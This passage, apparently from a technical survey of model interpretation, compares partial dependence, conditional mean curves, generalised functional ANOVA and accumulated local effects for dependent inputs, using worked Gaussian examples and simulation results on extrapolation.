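Iwasawa and Matsumori examine a version of the m_u that subtracts the average from every component, so it satisfies the first requirement by construction. Apart from the centring, this is the decomposition that Hiabu and colleagues had published in 2023, although Iwasawa and Matsumori write that they know of no earlier paper that discusses it.

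Iwasawa and Matsumori's counterexample is also x1·x2·x3, where x3 is independent of the other two inputs and x1 and x2 have a covariance of 1. The partial dependence curve for x3 is then x3 itself, and the surface for x1 and x3 is zero everywhere. Subtracting the curves from the surface gives a pair interaction of −x3, which does not involve x1. If we decompose −x3 again, its pair interaction is zero, so idempotence fails. Its main effect for x3 is −x3 rather than zero, so operational orthogonality fails too. They conclude that the decomposition is inappropriate in practice, though "not entirely unreasonable" because it satisfies relevance.

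Gevaert and Saeys show that idempotence can fail with only two inputs if the components are not centred. For x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where the inputs have mean zero and covariance c, the pair interaction is x1·x2 + c. Decomposing this interaction again returns it unchanged, but also gives a constant of 2c and two main effects of −c each. They prove that any linear decomposition is idempotent exactly when averaging out two groups of inputs in turn gives the same result as averaging them out together. This condition holds under Q, but not when the groups are dependent and drawn jointly.

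The idea of checking a component by decomposing it again comes from Apley and Zhu. Their *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) proves this "orthogonality-like property" for accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence. Passing the check does not guarantee a sensible result, because, as Gevaert and Saeys note, putting all of f into the last component also gives an idempotent decomposition. In their view, nobody has yet found a precise definition of a pure interaction that fully captures the intuition.

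In the counterexample, m_13 still cannot be read as an interaction, because it depends on x3 alone. But this problem can arise only if f has an interaction of at least three inputs. If f has none, each m_u differs from g_u only by a constant, and centring is enough to make the components of f pass both of the checks that failed.

For other models, Iwasawa and Matsumori offer a repair that they call the "PD-based proper" decomposition. Instead of subtracting the components of f from PD_u, it treats PD_u as a function in its own right, decomposes it by the same rule and keeps only the component for u. For a pair of inputs this gives

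PD_12(v1, v2) − E_P[PD_12(v1, X2)] − E_P[PD_12(X1, v2)] + constant

where the constant makes the result average to zero. They prove that the repaired version meets all six requirements.

In the Gaussian example, the surface PD_12 is flat, so the repaired pair interaction is zero. The main effects are still ρ23·x1, ρ13·x2 and ρ12·x3, and the three-way interaction becomes x1·x2·x3 minus their sum. With correlations of 0.5, the variances of these components sum to 2.75, which is much closer to the function's variance of 3.5 than the 11 from the m_u.

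After the repair, the components for the subsets of u no longer always add up to PD_u. In the example, the repaired components for x1, x2 and the pair add up to ρ23·x1 + ρ13·x2, but PD_12 is zero. No repair can restore idempotence here and also keep the sums correct, because by the uniqueness theorem the m_u are the only components that reproduce every partial dependence function, and in this example they fail idempotence.

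The repaired components are easier to interpret in a plot of one interaction because they contain no leftover slopes. But the m_u are the right ones for calculations that add up components, including the Shapley values that divide a prediction among its inputs. For a single input, both versions equal the ordinary partial dependence curve up to a constant, so the objection does not affect one-variable plots.

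## Other definitions of an effect for dependent inputs

A partial dependence curve does not account for dependence between the plotted input and the other inputs, because the complement keeps the same distribution at every plotted value. Three other definitions do: the conditional mean curve, the main effect in the generalised functional ANOVA, and accumulated local effects (ALE). All four curves have the same shape when the inputs are independent, but they can all differ for the same model when the inputs are dependent.

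### Conditional mean curves

The conditional mean curve of x1 is the average prediction among the cases that have a given value of x1:

M_1(v) = E_P[f(X) | X1 = v]

With real data, one averages the predictions for the rows whose x1 is close to v. A stored list of predictions is enough, since f is evaluated only on rows in the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* calls the result an M plot, short for marginal plot, and warns that some software uses "marginal plot" to mean a partial dependence plot.

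M_1 is the best guess at the prediction from x1 alone, because no other function of x1 has a smaller mean squared difference from f under P. But M_1 also depends on how the other inputs vary with x1, which is why Friedman rejected it as a description of f. Apley and Zhu give the example f = x1 + x2², where x2 is almost equal to x1. The conditional mean curve of x1 is then close to x1 + x1², and that of x2 is close to x2 + x2². The two plots look alike, although f is linear in x1 and quadratic in x2. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias, where a regression on x1 alone attributes to x1 the effects of the inputs that correlate with it.

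The mixing carries over to a decomposition built on conditional means, in which each component is

c_u(v) = E_P[f(X) | X_u = v] − (sum of c_s(v) over all smaller sets s inside u)

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply this recursion to f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Among cases with x1 = v, the average of X2 is ρ·v, so the components are

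main effect of x1: (β1 + β2ρ)·x1

main effect of x2: (β2 + β1ρ)·x2

interaction: −β2ρ·x1 − β1ρ·x2

Each main effect contains part of the other, and the decomposition has an interaction term even though the function is additive. For example, if β1 = 0, β2 = 1 and ρ = 0.5, then f = x2 does not depend on x1, yet x1 has the main effect 0.5·x1, which is cancelled by an "interaction" of −0.5·x1. The partial dependence components m_u avoid this problem because they are zero for any interaction that f does not contain.

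The variances of the components do not sum to the variance of f either. With β1 = β2 = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the components have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which total 5.25, but the variance of f is 3.

Owen and Prieur call this recursion the Stone–Hooker ANOVA. The name is confusing because the decomposition Stone and Hooker actually proposed handles the same example correctly.

### The generalised functional ANOVA

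Ferrere and colleagues trace the generalised functional ANOVA to Stone's 1994 work on estimating functions with splines, which already contained the rule that identifies the components. In 2007 Giles Hooker recast it as an optimisation problem for dependent inputs and gave it its name. The problem is to choose one component h_u for every set u so that their sum is as close as possible to f in mean square under P, subject to hierarchical orthogonality:

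E_P[h_u(X_u)·b(X_t)] = 0 for every set t strictly inside u and every function b

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, use an equivalent condition that is easier to check. The conditional average of h_u, given all of its inputs except one, must be zero:

E_P[h_u(X_u) | all inputs in u except x_j] = 0 for every j in u

The components g_u also average to zero over each of their inputs, but that average uses the input's marginal distribution, whereas the average here uses its conditional distribution given the other inputs.

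For two inputs, the condition leads to a pair of equations. Take f = h_∅ + h_1 + h_2 + h_12 and average both sides given x1. The interaction vanishes, and the same happens when we average given x2:

M_1(v) − h_∅ = h_1(v) + E_P[h_2(X2) | X1 = v]

M_2(v) − h_∅ = h_2(v) + E_P[h_1(X1) | X2 = v]

The constant h_∅ is the average prediction. The conditional mean curve of x1 is therefore the main effect of x1 plus the contribution from x2 that arises because the inputs are dependent. Solving the equations together removes that contribution. In Owen and Prieur's linear example, the solution is h_1 = β1·x1 and h_2 = β2·x2, with no interaction.

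Apley and Zhu argue that functional ANOVA cannot return these terms for x1 + x2 when the inputs are correlated, because its main effects must be uncorrelated. This is a fair criticism of any decomposition that requires uncorrelated main effects, but hierarchical orthogonality allows them to correlate.

With two inputs, h_∅ + h_1 + h_2 is also the additive function closest to f under P, because h_12 is orthogonal to every function of a single input. When the inputs are independent, the partial dependence curves have this property too. With more than two inputs the property can fail, because h_12 may be correlated with a function of x3.

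Variance shares are harder to define when the main effects are correlated. Chastaing and colleagues define the share of a set u as the variance of h_u plus its covariances with the other components, divided by the variance of f. These shares add up to 1 but can be negative. For f = 3·x1 − x2, where each input has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of f is 9 + 1 − 3 = 7. The share of x1 is (9 − 1.5)/7, or 107%, and the share of x2 is (1 − 1.5)/7, or −7%. Owen and Prieur object that an input the model does not use would have a share of zero and so rank above x2, which the model does use.

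### When the decomposition exists

If x2 always equals x1, the function f = x1 could have h_1 = x1 and h_2 = 0, or h_1 = 0 and h_2 = x2. A unique decomposition therefore requires some limit on how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

Chastaing and colleagues prove that there is exactly one decomposition if some constant κ > 0 satisfies

joint density ≥ κ × (density of the inputs in u) × (density of the complement)

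for every set u. In words, no combination may be too much rarer than it would be if the two groups were independent. The height and weight population meets the condition with κ = 0.4, since the rare combinations are 0.4 times as common under P as under Q.

Owen and Prieur point out that this condition excludes many cases. It fails if values that each input can take separately cannot occur together, as when two inputs are uniform over the triangle where x1 ≤ x2. Engineers often face such constraints. The condition fails even for Gaussian inputs with any nonzero correlation, because the density ratio falls towards zero where the inputs take extreme values against the direction of the correlation.

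*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) replaces this condition with two weaker ones. The first is that two groups of inputs have no information in common beyond the inputs they share, which rules out one group determining another. The second is that a matrix with a row and a column for every group of inputs is positive definite. The matrix has ones on the diagonal. Every other entry is minus the largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing the part of each function that can be predicted from the inputs the groups share. Positive definiteness roughly means that the dependences are not too strong in combination.

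With only two inputs, the matrix has one correlation to check, and it must be less than 1. For a Gaussian pair, the largest correlation between a function of x1 and a function of x2 is |ρ|. The decomposition therefore exists and is unique for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, including the cases that the density condition excludes.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also stress that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice. A different rule would give a different decomposition, which could also be unique. The existence theorems make the h_u well defined but do not show that they are the right description of f.

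### Explicit formulas

For a long time the components were known to exist, but outside special cases nobody had a formula for them. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, found one for inputs with finitely many values. They build the components from functions that divide a pattern of signs by a probability. For two yes/no inputs, the pair function is

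+1/(share of the combination) if the inputs match

−1/(share of the combination) if they differ

In the height and weight population, the function is 2.5 for the two common combinations and −10 for the two rare ones. Among short people, 80% are light and 20% heavy, so it averages 0.8·2.5 − 0.2·10 = 0. It also averages zero among tall people, among light people and among heavy people. This happens because multiplying by a probability to take an average undoes the division by that probability, which leaves two terms of equal size and opposite sign. Every pure interaction in this population must be a multiple of this function.

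One decomposes a model by solving a system of linear equations for the coefficients of such functions. A solution exists for any dependence between the inputs, but it is unique only if every combination of input values occurs. Ordinary computers can solve the full system for up to about 10,000 combinations. Larger problems have to rely on the distinct rows in the data, and the solution can then depend on which functions one includes. Ferrere and colleagues favour functions with few inputs.

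Their later paper on continuous inputs uses the same idea. Legendre polynomials, each of which averages to zero between −1 and 1, replace the signs, and the density of the inputs in u replaces the probability. The proof requires every input to have a bounded range and the joint density to stay between two positive limits, so it does not cover Gaussian inputs. Under these conditions, the decomposition can be computed by estimating coefficients with least squares. In their experiments, main effects and pair interactions often captured most of the variance in the model's output.

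### Purifying an interaction table

Lengerich and colleagues offer a simpler method called purification. It starts with any table of interaction values and a weight for each cell. It subtracts each row's weighted average from the row and adds it to the main effect of the row's input. It then does the same for the columns, and keeps alternating between rows and columns until all the averages are zero. Each step moves a quantity from one term to another, so the model's predictions never change.

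One example is the model that predicts 1 for people who are both tall and heavy and 0 for everyone else, with the shares under P as weights.

| Interaction values | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After averaging by height | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| After averaging by weight | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| After averaging by height again | 0.064 | −0.256 | −0.544 | 0.136 |
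| In the limit | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Correcting the columns makes the row averages nonzero again, so one pass is not enough. After the first column step, the row averages are ±0.096, and each later correction is the previous one multiplied by 0.6, the correlation between height and weight. The limit is necessarily a multiple of the pair function above. Its four-corner sum is still 1, because removing main effects from a table cannot change that sum.

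In the purified model, being tall instead of short adds 0.5 to the prediction. Partial dependence also gives 0.5 because this population is symmetric, while the conditional mean curve rises by 0.8.

The algorithm returns the components h_u if the weights are the shares under P, and the components g_u, after a single pass, if they are the shares under Q. Ferrere and colleagues say its main limitation is that it needs the data's density. A large table has many cells with few or no cases, and the weights of those cells are hard to estimate.

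### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu wanted a curve that uses only realistic combinations of inputs, like the conditional mean curve, without picking up the effects of other inputs. Their solution is to average changes in f instead of its values. If f is differentiable,

ALE_1(v) = ∫ E_P[∂f/∂x1 (z, W) | X1 = z] dz − constant

where z runs from the lowest value of x1 up to v. At each z, one takes the slope of f with respect to x1, averages it over the cases that actually have x1 = z, and adds up these average slopes along the way. The constant makes the curve average zero over the population.

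In practice, one divides the range of x1 into intervals, usually with equal numbers of rows. For each row in an interval, one computes the prediction with x1 at the upper end minus the prediction with x1 at the lower end, keeping the row's other inputs fixed. The curve rises over that interval by the average of these differences. Suppose f = x1·x2, and the interval from 2 to 3 contains two rows, with x2 equal to 2.5 and 3.5. The differences are 2.5 and 3.5, so the curve rises by 3. This procedure also works for tree models, which have jumps instead of slopes.

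Taking differences prevents the mixing. For f = x1 + x2², the difference for a row is

(upper end + x2²) − (lower end + x2²) = upper end − lower end

and x2 drops out, however closely it follows x1. Distant evaluation does not arise either, because x1 moves only to the ends of the row's own interval.

ALE and the conditional mean curve differ by exactly what x1 reveals about the other inputs:

slope of M_1 = slope of ALE_1 + change in the average of f caused by the shift in W's distribution

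If x2 always equals x1, for instance, the conditional mean curve of x1·x2 is x1². The ALE curve accumulates only the slope with respect to x1, which is x2 and therefore equals x1, so it is ½·x1² up to a constant. It leaves out the other half of the product's growth, which comes from x2 growing with x1.

For a pair of inputs, ALE divides their range into a grid of small cells. It computes the second-order difference in f across the four corners of each cell, averaged over the rows in that cell. It then accumulates these differences over the grid and subtracts the accumulated result's own ALE main effects. The average prediction, main effects, pair effects and higher-order effects add up to f.

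ALE also takes little compute. A curve takes 2n predictions for n rows, however many intervals it has, and a pair surface takes 4n. Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a model of bicycle rentals, using 100 intervals for ALE. ALE took less than a second for a curve or a surface, while partial dependence took about 5 seconds for a curve and 8 minutes for a surface. For tree models, the exact algorithms described earlier have since removed much of this advantage. However, ALE accumulates effects along an ordered feature, so the analyst has to invent an order for unordered categories such as countries.

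### One function under four definitions

Let f = x1·x2, where the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Among cases with x1 = v, X2 has mean ρ·v and variance 1 − ρ². This gives

E_P[X2² − 1 | X1 = v] = ρ²v² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²·(v² − 1)

Under every definition, the centred effect of x1 turns out to be a multiple of x1² − 1.

**Partial dependence.** Fixing x1 at v and averaging over all of X2 gives v·E_P[X2] = 0. The multiple is 0.

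The **ALE** of x1 accumulates the average slope of f with respect to x1. That slope is x2, which averages ρ·z among cases with x1 = z. Accumulating ρ·z up to v gives (ρ/2)·v² plus a constant, and centring turns this into (ρ/2)·(v² − 1). The first version of the ALE paper gave twice this value, and the 2019 revision corrected it.

**Generalised functional ANOVA.** By symmetry, try h_1 = a·(x1² − 1) and h_2 = a·(x2² − 1). The left side of the first of the two equations is ρ·v² − ρ, so

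ρ·(v² − 1) = a·(v² − 1) + a·ρ²·(v² − 1)

and a = ρ/(1 + ρ²).

The **conditional mean curve** at v is the average of f among cases with x1 = v, which is v·ρ·v = ρ·v². The overall average is ρ, so the centred curve is ρ·(v² − 1) and the multiple is ρ.

| Definition | Multiple of x1² − 1 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Error of the additive approximation, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
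| ALE | ρ/2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | ρ/(1 + ρ²) | 0.099 | 0.4 | 0.497 | 0.45 |
| Conditional mean curve | ρ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

When the dependence is weak, the generalised functional ANOVA effect almost coincides with the conditional mean curve, because little of one input's effect is included in the other's. As the correlation approaches 1, the generalised functional ANOVA effect approaches the ALE effect instead. The function is then nearly x1², and the decomposition assigns half of it to each input.

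Chastaing and colleagues solve the two equations by alternating between them, which shows how the two definitions are related. If h_2 starts at 0 and ρ = 0.5, the first equation gives h_1 the multiple 0.5, which is the conditional mean curve. The second equation then gives h_2 the multiple 0.5 − 0.25·0.5 = 0.375. Substituting this into the first equation changes the multiple for h_1 to 0.5 − 0.25·0.375 = 0.406, and with further rounds both multiples converge to 0.4.

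The last column of the table shows how well each definition works as an additive summary of f in the real population. We add the centred effects of x1 and x2 to the average prediction and compute the mean squared difference from f. If both effects have the multiple a, this comes to

1.25 − 4a + 5a²

which is smallest at a = 0.4, as the theory requires. The variance of f is 1.25, so the partial dependence curves capture none of it, while the main effects of the generalised functional ANOVA capture 64%. This is no reason to think that the partial dependence curves are wrong. Raising everyone's x1 by the same amount really would leave the average prediction unchanged. But the theorem that they give the best additive approximation needs independence, and here it fails badly.

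The interaction in the generalised functional ANOVA is what remains:

h_12 = x1·x2 − 0.5 − 0.4·(x1² − 1) − 0.4·(x2² − 1)

Subtracting the average from a product is therefore not enough to make it a pure interaction. Chastaing and colleagues make this mistake in their first numerical example, f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, with inputs drawn from a mixture of independent and positively correlated Gaussians. They give the interaction as x1·x2 minus its average, which is positive. When x1 = 0, the product is always zero, so the conditional average of their interaction is negative when it should be zero. The variance shares they list as exact for this example do not follow from their definition.

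### Additive models and ignored inputs

The four curves for x1·x2 differ because the function has an interaction. Suppose instead that f is additive, f = a1(x1) + … + ad(xd).

- The partial dependence curve of x1 is a1 plus a constant, as shown earlier.
- For ALE, the slope of f with respect to x1 is the slope of a1, whatever the other inputs are. Accumulating it returns a1 plus a constant.
- In the generalised functional ANOVA, the only smaller set inside {1} is the empty set, so a main effect only has to average zero. The terms a1, …, ad satisfy this after centring, and since the decomposition is unique, they are the main effects.
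- The conditional mean curve is a1(v) plus the conditional average of every other term given x1 = v. It equals a1 up to a constant only if those averages add up to something that does not vary with v.

The same three definitions also give no effect to an input x1 that f does not depend on. Partial dependence and ALE both change x1 while holding the other inputs fixed, so the value of f stays the same. In the generalised functional ANOVA, one can decompose f over the inputs it depends on and set every component with x1 to zero. This satisfies all the conditions, and because the decomposition is unique, it must be the decomposition of f.

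If f = a(x1)·b(x2), the partial dependence curve for x1 is a(x1) times a constant, however x1 and x2 depend on each other, but the ALE curve is guaranteed to have this form only when x1 and x2 are independent. Apley and Zhu doubt that this property is even desirable for dependent inputs.

### Describing the model or describing the data

Partial dependence curves reflect the formula of f more closely, while conditional averages better reflect the population. People usually describe this as a choice between being faithful to the model and being faithful to the data. This choice is separate from Zhao's distinction between explaining a machine and explaining the real world, because none of these curves requires a causal claim about outcomes.

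People who want to describe the model hold that an input has no effect if f does not use it. Apley and Zhu mention regulators who need to know that a credit model does not penalise applicants for their age. Suppose the model uses income but not age, and income rises with age. The conditional mean curve for age then slopes, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the model uses age. Older applicants in this population do receive different scores on average, however. A regulator who cares about outcomes for age groups would want the conditional mean curve, because the partial dependence curve is flat and would not show this difference.

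An opposing premise, which seems just as reasonable, is that two models should have the same explanation if they make the same predictions for every case that can occur, since they could not be distinguished using the data or in any application. The two premises contradict each other. For example, if x2 always equals x1, then f = x1 and f = x2 make the same predictions for every case that can occur. They must have the same explanation under the second premise, but under the first premise x1 has an effect in f = x1 and none in f = x2.

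When two inputs determine each other, they carry the same information, but the model may use them very differently. No definition of an effect can reflect both facts. Owen and Prieur's measure of importance reflects the shared information. For f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where x1 is always 1,000,000 times x2, it treats the inputs as equal, which they find reasonable because either one determines f completely. Partial dependence and ALE instead reflect how the model uses each input, so they give x1 a much larger effect. The generalised functional ANOVA does not cover this case, because its existence conditions exclude perfect dependence.

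The next disagreement is about whether a correlation between the plotted input and the others should change the curve. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, argues that it should not, using

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

with Gaussian inputs that average 10 and 50 and have standard deviations of 2 and 5. The partial dependence curve of x2 is 210 + 0.5·x2 for any correlation. The ALE curve is a straight line with the same slope if the correlation is 0, but it bends if the inputs are correlated:

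correlation −0.9: 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2² + constant

correlation 0.9: −1.3·x2 + 0.018·x2² + constant

At x2 = 40, the slope of the ALE curve is 0.86 in the first population and 0.14 in the second. At x2 = 60, the two slopes are swapped. Grömping calls ALE "conceptually flawed" when correlations and interactions both matter. Apley and Zhu say the main effect cannot be expected to exclude an effect that depends on a correlated input, and Grömping replies that the same excuse would also apply to the conditional mean curve.

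That comparison goes too far, since ALE recovers additive functions and gives no effect to ignored inputs, and the conditional mean curve does neither. The bend also reflects real slopes of f. The slope with respect to x2 is −0.5 + 0.1·x1. When the correlation is −0.9, cases with x2 = 40 have an average x1 of 13.6, so for them f rises by 0.86 per unit of x2 on average. Grömping's objection is stronger as a point about reading the plot. For every case, f is a straight line in x2, so no case whose x2 moved from 40 to 60 would follow the bent curve. ALE joins the slopes of different groups of cases, while the partial dependence curve averages responses that each case would have.

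Partial dependence also depends on the population, since it averages over the marginal distribution of the other inputs. The only disagreement is about whether an effect should also depend on how those inputs are related to x2.

Partial dependence also assumes, as most of its rivals do not, that predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs are meaningful. This is safe when f is a formula that holds everywhere, as in these examples. But a flexible model fitted to data is unconstrained where there are no cases, and Grömping accepts that partial dependence then averages in some poor predictions. The suggested remedy is to split the rows by a correlated input and draw a separate partial dependence curve for each group, covering only the range of values found in that group. In a random forest for the fuel economy of 392 cars, these curves fall steeply with engine displacement for the cars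 with the least horsepower and hardly at all for those with the most.

Apley and Zhu call the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret a main effect alone when there are strong interactions. The advice is sound, but people usually draw main-effect plots before they know which interactions a model has, so Grömping wants these plots to make sense even when interactions are present.

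Fumagalli and colleagues order the ways of handling the other inputs by how much of the input distribution they use. At one end, the other inputs are fixed at a single reference point. For f = x1·x2 and a reference point (b1, b2), the effect of x1 is b2·(x1 − b1), which depends on the chosen point but not on any distribution. Partial dependence comes next and uses the marginal distribution of the other inputs. Conditional averaging is at the far end and uses the whole joint distribution. ALE and the generalised functional ANOVA do not fit this scale well. Both use conditional distributions, yet neither gives an effect to an input that the model ignores, so using the input distribution does not by itself cause the mixing that Friedman objected to.

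## Predictions far from the data and how much they distort the curves

Most of the examples so far have treated f as a formula that holds everywhere. A fitted model learns only from the combinations of inputs in its training data, but a partial dependence function also averages the model's predictions for other combinations, where the data do not determine f. This problem is separate from the algebra of the previous sections. The product x1·x2·x3, for example, has a partial dependence slope that its ANOVA main effect lacks, even when f is known exactly.

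Suppose that r is a function that equals zero for every combination of inputs that occurs in the population. Then f and f + r make the same prediction for every real case, and no test on real cases can tell them apart. Their partial dependence functions nevertheless differ by the average of r:

PD_u of (f + r) = PD_u of f + E_P[r(v, W)]

If v never occurs together with some values of W, r can take any value at those combinations, and so can its average. The two models have identical conditional mean curves. In most real data the unusual combinations are rare rather than impossible, so the data constrain f there only weakly.

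Hooker warned in 2007 that when inputs are dependent, common ways of examining a model can give too much weight to regions of very low probability. This was a reason for defining the generalised functional ANOVA under the joint distribution. *Model Interpretation* (2018) adds that flexible models are unreliable outside the region covered by the data if the true function changes sharply and behaves differently there.

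### Apley's simulation

Apley demonstrated the problem with a simulation in 2016, which also appears in the 2020 journal version of *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, written with Zhu. The simulation has 200 cases with two inputs. Each case starts at a random point on the line x2 = x1, between 0 and 1, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 then shifts each input. Among cases with x1 = 0.3, about 95% have x2 between 0.16 and 0.44. The partial dependence at x1 = 0.3 averages over the whole range of x2, so about 70% of the evaluations fall outside that band.

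The true outcome is x1 + x2². This function is additive, so its partial dependence curves are a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2. Any other shape must come from errors in the fitted model.

Apley and Zhu first fitted a regression tree to outcomes without noise, using cross-validation to choose its size of 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for x1 is much too high around x1 = 0.2 because the tree's predictions are far too high in the corner with small x1 and large x2, where there are no cases. The curve for x2 is too low at small values because of errors in the opposite corner. The ALE curves, which use only small changes around real cases, stay close to the true line and parabola.

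They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcomes and fitted a neural network with ten hidden units, repeating this on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks still predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975 when the best achievable was about 0.972. Cross-validation cannot reveal the errors in the curves because it tests a model on cases that resemble the training data.

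Apley and Zhu also give a real example, a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 17,393 hours of data. The ALE curve for "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account, peaks at about 26°C and then falls. The partial dependence curve keeps rising, even above 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, since nobody knows the true effect. The model also includes the actual temperature, and the data give little basis for dividing an effect between two such similar inputs. But the partial dependence curve does use predictions for some absurd cases, such as winter hours that feel like 40°C.

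ALE does not make it safer to predict the effect of a large change in one input. Apley and Zhu warn against reading either kind of curve as the response to moving x2 across its whole range while x1 stays fixed. Such a move would leave the region covered by the data even if f is additive. An ALE curve joins many local effects, and the data support only those local effects.

### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

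Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied what models do in the empty regions. They point out that changing pregnancy status without regard to sex would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In their simplest experiment, the outcome depends only on x1 and noise, and a second input, x2, is strongly correlated with x1. They fitted random forests to 200 cases and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions changed only with x1 near the data, but also changed with x2 in the empty corners.

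This happens because every leaf of a tree is a rectangle that must contain some training cases. A leaf that covers an empty corner must therefore extend into a region with data. That region can have the same x1 as the corner or the same x2, depending on the splits, and the forest averages over both kinds of tree.

Suppose that all training cases are at (0, 0), with outcome 0, or at (1, 1), with outcome 1. The true outcome equals x1, but a tree can fit the data perfectly by splitting on either input. If half of the trees split on x1 and half on x2, the forest predicts 0.5 at (0, 1) and at (1, 0). If the two kinds of case are also equally common, the partial dependence curves for x1 and x2 both go from 0.25 to 0.75. The curves correctly describe the forest, which does use x2, but they show half of the effect as coming from x2, which has no effect on the true outcome.

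The neural networks' predictions varied much more from one dataset to the next in the empty corners than near the data. The error in a network's curve may therefore change with each refit, whereas a forest may repeat the same error every time.

Linear regression avoids these distortions because its fitted function is additive. As Hooker and Mentch note, the distortions require both dependent inputs and a flexible model, but this combination is very common.

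One could draw each ICE curve only over the values plausible for that case. This works for individual curves but requires estimating the conditional distribution. However, averaging only the plausible parts would bring back the flaw of the conditional mean curve, because different cases would contribute at different values of x1. Hooker and Mentch instead suggest fitting an additive model to the predictions of f at real cases, which requires no extrapolation.

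### Rebuilding a model from its curves

One can check how well a set of curves describes the model without knowing the true effects. Selbæk and Hammer add up the curves, adjust only the overall level of the sum, and compare it with the model's predictions for new cases. Their score, R², is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the sum reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match and negative if the sum does worse than a constant equal to the average prediction.

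One test for dependence between the inputs is to refit the curves with least-squares weights. The *refitting gain* is the resulting increase in R² as a percentage of the R² before refitting. It should be close to zero when the inputs are independent, by the theorem on additive approximations.

To control the dependence between inputs, Selbæk and Hammer built nine synthetic designs, each with 2,000 cases and eight Gaussian inputs. Five have independent inputs, with interactions accounting for 0% to 75% of the variation. In three others, every pair of inputs has the same correlation, set to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.85 depending on the design. The last is a regression task with correlation 0.2. They trained four types of model on each design, including a support vector machine, which here makes predictions from a case's distances to selected training cases. The table shows the refitting gains for partial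 dependence.

| Model | Independent inputs | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.85 | R² at 0.85, unfitted and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −0.3% to 0.3% | 2.4% | 18% | 59% | 0.541, 0.813 |
| Support vector machine | −0.4% to 0.1% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 38% | 0.623, 0.798 |
| Gradient boosting | −0.1% to 0.3% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 7.1% | 0.885, 0.947 |
| Random forest | −4.1% to −1.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.905, 0.940 |

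With independent inputs, refitting gained almost nothing at any level of interaction, and it made the random forests slightly worse. At high correlations, the unfitted curves reproduced the tree models well and the two smooth models poorly. The largest percentages partly reflect how the gains were averaged, probably because runs with a low unfitted R² raise the average percentage. The last column implies gains of about 50% for the neural network and 28% for the support vector machine.

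Selbæk and Hammer suggest that trees are less affected because their predictions for unfamiliar inputs cannot go beyond the values in their leaves, while smooth models may return values that are too high or too low, but they say they have not tested this. The explanation is partly plausible, since all four types of model were trained on the same data and the contrast must therefore come from the models. But a limit on the predictions cannot be the whole explanation, because the three designs with the highest correlations are classification tasks. For these, the study uses predicted probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 for every model.

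A small gain from refitting does not show that the curves of tree models are free of extrapolation errors either, because errors that shift an effect from one variable to another cancel when the curves are added. In the forest with two kinds of training case, the average prediction is 0.5 and the two curves add up to exactly 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The unfitted R² is therefore 1 and refitting gains nothing, even though the curves assign half of x1's effect to x2.

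### Results on real data

Selbæk and Hammer also compared partial dependence with ALE, SHAP and LIME on 13 real datasets with 270 to 8,192 rows. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model around each case. Both produce numbers for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer turned these into curves by sorting the cases into 20 bins by an input's value and averaging that input's contributions in each bin.

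| Source of the curves | R², unfitted | R², refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Binned predictions, with no explanation method | – | 0.781 |

The scores do depend on the shapes of the curves. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each partial dependence curve, R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654.

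SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. On the synthetic designs with independent inputs it was slightly worse, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts. Most of its lead on real data comes from differences in scale, since giving each curve a single weight reduces the lead from 0.096 to 0.018. The main version of SHAP in the study replaces absent inputs with values from other rows, so it extrapolates just as partial dependence does, and its lead can't be explained by avoiding unrealistic inputs.

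ALE avoids distant extrapolation, but its lead over partial dependence is only 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance. Selbæk and Hammer suggest another explanation that they have not tested, that ALE gains from how it handles dependence and loses about as much from how it handles interactions. When they used the unfitted curves to predict the original outcomes instead, partial dependence did better than ALE, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) of 0.890 against 0.870. The original models reached 0.917.

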